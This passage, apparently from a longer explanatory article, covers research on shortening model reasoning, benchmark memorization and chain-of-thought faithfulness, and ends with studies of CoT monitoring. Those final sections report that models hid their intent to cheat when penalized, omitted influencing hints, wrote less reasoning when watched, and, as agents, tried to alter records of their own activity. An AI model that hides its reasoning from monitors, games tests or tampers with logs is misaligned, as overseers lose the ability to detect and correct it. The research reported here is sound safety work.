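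In a workflow, a program can draw fewer samples, or it can use length to choose among them. Zeng and colleagues propose a "shortest majority vote", which divides the number of votes for an answer by the logarithm of the average length of the solutions behind it. The logarithm makes length count for little. An answer supported by three solutions averaging 4,000 tokens beats one supported by four solutions only if those four average more than about 63,000 tokens. The method is mostly a tie-breaker, which explains its modest gains. With 16 samples on AIME, it raised the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's score from 72.9% to 73.8% and slightly lowered QwQ's. It helped more with two samples, where an ordinary vote ties whenever the answers differ.

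Imitation learning can teach a model to reason briefly if the examples are short. Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason at low, medium or high effort, using 1,300 problems that QwQ had solved at three different lengths. This model answered 50,000 more problems at all three levels, and the researchers kept the shortest correct answer to each. They trained the original model on these answers and, for comparison, trained another copy on correct answers chosen at random.

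Training on the shortest answers gave better results with fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the model scored 95.8% with 412 tokens per answer, against 95.0% with 938 for the comparison model. On AIME 2024, it scored 43.3% against 39.3%, a difference of little more than one problem in 30. It used only about 6% fewer tokens there, so it had learned to shorten its answers mainly on easier problems. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to the mistakes in long solutions, which a model trained on them learns along with the corrections. In a sample of 100 problems, the solutions written at higher effort contained more rounds of reasoning with errors.

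### Removing the steps altogether

Training can go further and remove written steps until none are left. In the result, called implicit chain of thought, the model has learned from worked reasoning but answers without writing any. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with a model that wrote out the steps of long multiplication, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. They deleted the first token of the steps from the training examples, trained the model until it adjusted, then kept deleting tokens and retraining until only the question and the answer remained.

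GPT-2 Small, a model with just 117 million parameters, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, and it was 11 times as fast as the version that wrote its steps. Training on questions and answers alone gave 0% accuracy. But a model has a fixed number of layers to compute an answer, and GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to multiply eleven-digit numbers without writing any steps. When it wrote some of them, it got over 70% right and was four times as fast as the version that wrote them all.

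The reasoning for word problems was harder to compress. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 51% on GSM8K without writing out its steps, compared with 68% when it wrote them and 38% when it was trained without any written steps. Later research has tried to train hidden reasoning more reliably. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes a method that supervises each hidden step during training, whereas some earlier methods supervised only the answer. People also can't inspect steps that a model never writes.

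### Rewards that take length into account

Lee says R1's reasoning is very long because nobody taught the model to take length into account. Its reward did not depend on length, so a correct answer of 300 tokens earned the same as one of 30,000.

Lee had studied a related problem before reasoning models appeared. In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built a set of 2,978 questions that already contain their answers. One describes a sea monster that has eaten 847 people over three hundred years and asks how many people it has eaten in that time. ChatGPT calculated an answer of about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Across the whole set, 47% of ChatGPT's answers included calculations. Of those, 61% were correct, compared with 97% of the answers without calculations. Flawed questions may explain some of that gap, since only about 85% of the set passed a manual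 check.

In 2024, Chiang and Lee suspected that the learned reward models used to train those chat models gave higher scores to long answers. They couldn't access the reward models, so they used GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges instead. Even when the long answer was wrong and the short one right, GPT-4 chose the long one 34% of the time. R1's reasoning reward neither favored nor penalized length, and the lack of a penalty was enough for its reasoning to grow long.

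Lee's slide puts a question mark after the idea of treating any reasoning above a certain length as bad. A limit of 2,000 tokens is far more than 17 × 24 needs, but it would penalize much of the reasoning that leads to right answers on AIME problems, where QwQ averaged over 7,600 tokens. Lee therefore turns to three papers whose rewards depend on relative length.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns

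reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to that question, α sets how much brevity matters, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer about 0.85. Since α is less than 1, even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

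The pressure to shorten answers is stronger on easier questions. When every sampled answer is right, only length distinguishes them, but on a hard question the difference between right and wrong outweighs length. Consistent with this, after only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 30% fewer on the harder MATH problems and 16% fewer on AIME 2024. Accuracy stayed about the same on GSM8K, dropped by 1% on MATH and rose slightly on AIME.

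Luo and colleagues compare each new answer with the original model's performance. Their reward is the sum of two parts. The first is the original model's average length divided by the new answer's length, minus 1. The second is a weight times the difference between the new answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the original model's accuracy on that question. Suppose the original averages 2,000 tokens and is right half the time, and the weight is 2. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0 + 1 = 1, and a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 1 + 1 = 2. But a wrong answer of 500 tokens also scores 3 − 1 = 2, whereas Arora and Zanette's formula would never let a wrong answer score as high as a correct one. In practice this problem seems small, perhaps because the training answers came from the original model, which rarely writes such short answers. Over three mathematics benchmarks, QwQ's average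 length fell from 1,717 tokens to about 1,120, and its accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.3%.

The third paper, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), reports on the Chinese reasoning model of that name. Du, Gao and colleagues also added a length penalty to the reward during reinforcement learning. Arora and Zanette consider this penalty similar in principle to theirs, but without a setting that lets a developer choose how much accuracy to trade for brevity.

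### Choosing the length in advance

All these methods shorten a model's reasoning by an amount fixed in training. A user may prefer to choose the length, with less reasoning for a quick question and more for an important one. Putting a token limit in the prompt isn't enough, because R1 largely did not keep to such limits when Marjanović and colleagues tried them. A program can cut the reasoning off or add "Wait" to prolong it, but a cut may fall in the middle of a step.

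Lee's last method trains the model to obey. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each training question, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

where correctness is 1 or 0. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length earns 1. A correct answer of 1,500 tokens misses by 500 and earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 0. Correctness is worth as much as a gap of about 3,333 tokens, so the model should almost always put the right answer before the right length. A larger weight would make it more obedient and less accurate.

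Aggarwal and Welleck applied this to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the average length came within about 3% of the target, though the error was 20–40% on other kinds of questions. With budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same model did when its length was controlled by cutting off its reasoning or adding "Wait". The trained model had learned to complete a short argument instead of being cut off partway through a long one, as often happened with the other method.

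A model given an exact target of 3,600 tokens must use them all, even if the question needs only 50. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a variant that treats the number as a maximum and rewards correct answers for staying below it. It often did better than the exact version with as little as half the tokens. Within months, the makers of the Korean model HyperCLOVA X THINK adopted both the exact and maximum rewards. They trained it with five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

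In 2026, users of models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can set a named level of effort instead of a number of tokens. How many tokens each level uses depends on the model and the question. In Yang and colleagues' training data from 2025, low-effort solutions averaged 1,588 tokens, medium ones 2,536 and high ones 3,768. The researchers kept only problems on which the three lengths were clearly different, which exaggerates the spread somewhat. They also kept only problems that QwQ solved at every level, so on these questions a user would have paid 2.4 times as much for high effort as for low effort and got the same answer.

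## Does the visible reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A model's visible reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer, even when the answer is right. The model may have remembered the answer from its training data and needed hardly any reasoning. Or it may have reached the answer by a different route from the one it wrote down, which would be a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

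A model can recall an answer from memory and still report its reasoning faithfully, as when it writes "I know this problem, and the answer is 204." If it solves a new problem with a shortcut and then writes out a textbook derivation, the written reasoning isn't faithful, even though the model didn't rely on memory.

### Reasoning or memory?

In his slides on evaluation at National Taiwan University, dated 3 May 2025, Lee cites the *DeepSeek-R1* paper and then asks how many answers might come from "memory" (有多少答案可能是「記憶」出來的？). Popular test questions circulate online with their solutions, so pretraining data can include both. A model could then respond to a question with the answer it saw in training.

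Lee cites *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple altered grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They turned 100 problems into templates in which the names and numbers can change but the solution steps stay the same. They then generated 50 versions of each, or 5,000 questions in all.

Suppose a model can solve 80% of the problems and has memorized the answers to 60%, and that whether it has memorized an answer is unrelated to whether it can solve the problem. It scores 92% on the original problems, because it has memorized 60% of the answers and can solve four fifths of the remaining 40%. If the numbers in the problems are changed, the memorized answers are no longer correct and its score falls to 80%. It would score even lower if it still gave the memorized answers.

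Most models scored lower on the new versions, but the strongest ones lost little. Small drops are hard to interpret because chance alone makes a score of 90 out of 100 on the original questions uncertain by about three percentage points either way. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, the first public version of o1. The models seem to have applied a pattern from school problems, where nearly every number is needed for the answer. Memorized answers are a poor explanation for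 this mistake.

Lee also cites *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), in which Chen, Chi and colleagues changed only the order of the facts in a problem. For example, a problem might say that Ann has twice as many coins as Ben, that Ben has three more than Cat, and that Cat has four, but the solution uses these facts in reverse order. In tests of logical deduction, models did best when the facts came in the order the solution used them, and an unhelpful order could lower accuracy by more than 30%. A model that reasons at length can first copy the facts into a convenient order, which may make it less sensitive to their original order. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

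The researcher François Chollet proposed ARC-AGI in 2019 as a test in which every question is meant to be new. Each puzzle uses small grids of colored cells. A few solved examples illustrate a rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and the model has to apply the rule to another grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so old solutions should help little. Lee's slides link to a prompt for OpenAI's o3, in which the grids appear as rows of digits, and to the December 2024 report on o3's results. An early version of o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, had scored about 5%.

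OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. These differ from the test puzzles, but training on them still teaches a model the format and the common types of rule. The o3 scores are from the first version of ARC-AGI, and the organization that runs it released a harder version in March 2025.

Lee then turns to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating from chess in which the gap between two scores gives the expected share of wins. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of the time. Lee's slides add a term for factors other than the model's strength, and he cites the site's corrections for style and sentiment.

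Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B and wins 64% of the votes between them, which is odds of 1.78 to 1. If length alone multiplies the odds by 1.5, correcting for length reduces them to 1.19 to 1. A would then win only 54% of the votes, and its lead would shrink from 100 points to about 30.

Lee ends his slides with Goodhart's law, warning that an indicator stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The law applies to tests of memorization too. Now that GSM-Symbolic is public, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar variations, and a high score might then reflect practice on its 100 kinds of problem. Questions written after a model's training ends are safer, at least until they enter the next model's training data.

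### What Lee says about a model's account of itself

In his slides for a 2024 lecture at National Taiwan University on what language models "think", Lee suggests that an easy way to find out is to ask, since a language model can talk (語言模型會說話，所以「問」就完事了). A user can ask how confident the model is, for instance. On the last slide, he warns that the model's reply isn't guaranteed to be trustworthy. A viewer's notes, *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第11講:大型語言模型在「想」什麼呢?*, cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) as the source of this warning.

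In that paper, Turpin, Michael and colleagues put several solved multiple-choice questions before the real one and ordered the options in the solved questions so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the real question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. The models' explanations gave plausible reasons for choosing (A) but systematically left out the pattern. These were chat models from before o1, prompted to think step by step.

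Lee returned to the subject in his March 2025 National Taiwan University slides on how language models work internally. The last part is about letting a model state its thoughts directly. He repeats the advice to just ask the model, then says that a language model's thinking is actually transparent (其實語言模型的思維是透明的). He means that researchers can inspect the model's layers while it runs.

One tool for this is the logit lens. Normally a model converts only the output of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows the words they favor. In Lee's example, the model translates the French word *fleur* into Chinese as 花 ("flower"). *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), a study he cites, found that the middle layers of Llama 2 favored the English word before the last layers settled on the Chinese one. The model's output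 doesn't show this shift. In his autumn 2025 slides at National Taiwan University, Lee calls the method a way to peek at the model's "thinking process" (his quotation marks).

Another tool, Patchscopes, copies a layer's output for one phrase into a second prompt and has the model generate a description of it. When Lee uses his own name and prompts for a brief introduction, the model outputs that he is a teacher at Taiwan University; when he prompts for a secret, it outputs that he is a fat nerd. In the March slides, Lee asks whether the examples in the second prompt influence the result. Even a reading taken from inside the model can therefore depend on the researcher's prompt.

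In the March slides, "faithfulness" instead means how well a simplified model of a language model preserves the original's behavior. For example, researchers can fit a simple formula that turns the internal representation of "Taipei 101" into "Taipei". They then calculate what change to the representation would make the formula give "Kaohsiung", make that change in the real model, and see whether it also answers "Kaohsiung". Lee applies the same logic to single neurons. If a neuron is active whenever the model swears, that shows only a correlation, so the next step is to remove the neuron and see whether the model can still swear.

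In these slides, Lee doesn't apply this kind of test to R1's written reasoning or say whether that reasoning is faithful. His 2024 warning came before R1 and was about what language models say in general.

### Testing written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the model adds 340 and 68. If a researcher changes 340 to 350 and the model ends with 418, the answer depended on the text. If it still ends with 408, the model either didn't use the written step or corrected the error. The models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and made little use of it in others. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

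Hint experiments change the question to test whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a remark that an expert thinks the answer is C, and this time the model answers C. The hint probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. The disclosure rate is the share of these influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

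*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), made this test well known. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers that the hint influenced, and gives the rate in the earlier study as 39%.

*Lie to Me* gives three likely reasons for the difference. Its hints were more explicit, so they may have been easier to notice and mention. The version of R1 available through its online provider may have changed. The model that judged the answers also used a broader definition of acknowledgment. A broad definition might count reasoning that mentions the expert's opinion in passing, while a narrow one might require the model to admit that the opinion influenced its choice. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the hint and the judge, and neither figure is a general measure of R1's honesty. Even at the higher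 rate, R1 did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that hints influenced.

Chance can also distort the rate, because a model may change its answer when asked again, even without a hint. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 78 of them, a rate of 39%. If 40 of the switches would have happened anyway, the hint influenced only 160 answers, and the rate among those is about 49%. Researchers can estimate how many switches happen by chance by asking each original question several times.

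*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. The difference held for different types of cue and after a correction for false positives. The paper suggests that rule-based rewards may encourage faithfulness, but this is only a hypothesis, since not all developers have published how they trained their models. It is plausible for R1-Zero, which wasn't rewarded for making its reasoning look respectable. Readable reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful, though, because a tidy explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages but could still have been an accurate record of how it reached its answers.

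### Informative without being complete

Hint experiments test models on tasks where written steps matter least. To use a hint that the answer is C, a model only has to copy one letter, which it can do in one pass through the network. When a calculation is too long for one pass, as eleven-digit multiplication was for GPT-2 Small, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to produce the answer.

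METR, which evaluates AI models, made this argument in a 2025 reply to the hint studies, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues changed the hints so that models had to do some work to use them. The models then almost always disclosed in their reasoning that they had used the hint. This supports the idea that reasoning can be reliable about difficult steps while leaving out influences that take little work to use.

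The argument has a limit, because a model must write out a long calculation to carry it out but doesn't have to write down why it chose that calculation. Suppose an AI agent fixing a program must choose between two repairs. It may describe each repair accurately and in detail, since it couldn't plan them otherwise, but never mention that it chose one because the user seemed to favor it.

A partial record of a model's reasoning can still be useful for oversight. An agent that changes a software test may be fixing a faulty test or cheating, and the change may look the same in both cases. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the program doesn't work but the test should pass anyway, a monitor can flag the change. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The monitor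 is usually another language model, because agents write far more than people could read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, calls monitoring a model's visible reasoning an opportunity for AI safety but warns that it may be fragile. The paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect their ability to monitor reasoning. Training is one reason for concern. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. When the penalties were strong, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Developers who monitor reasoning to detect misbehavior therefore have a reason not to train the model on what the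 monitor finds.

### Is reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

Recent models can do more without writing down their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these models before release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

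凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, likens the change to mental arithmetic (心算). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. These times estimate the difficulty of mathematics problems, so they can't be applied directly to an agent's work. But they weaken the argument that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, since a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written steps doesn't have to reveal how it solved a 20-minute one.

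A model could also be selective about what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought on request, which it considered good news for monitoring. In the open-weight models it examined, control improved somewhat with size but declined quickly with longer reasoning and more post-training (training after pretraining). By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

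OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects both changes to the way developers build models. Wang, Low and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason without written steps improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

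This last finding seems to conflict with the decline that OpenAI reported in March. The effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards, so the amount of reinforcement learning alone is not enough to predict it. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that scaling towards more intelligent systems will make models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

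Models may also react to being watched. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is considerably less monitorable, yet when agents running on the model tried to alter the records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent.
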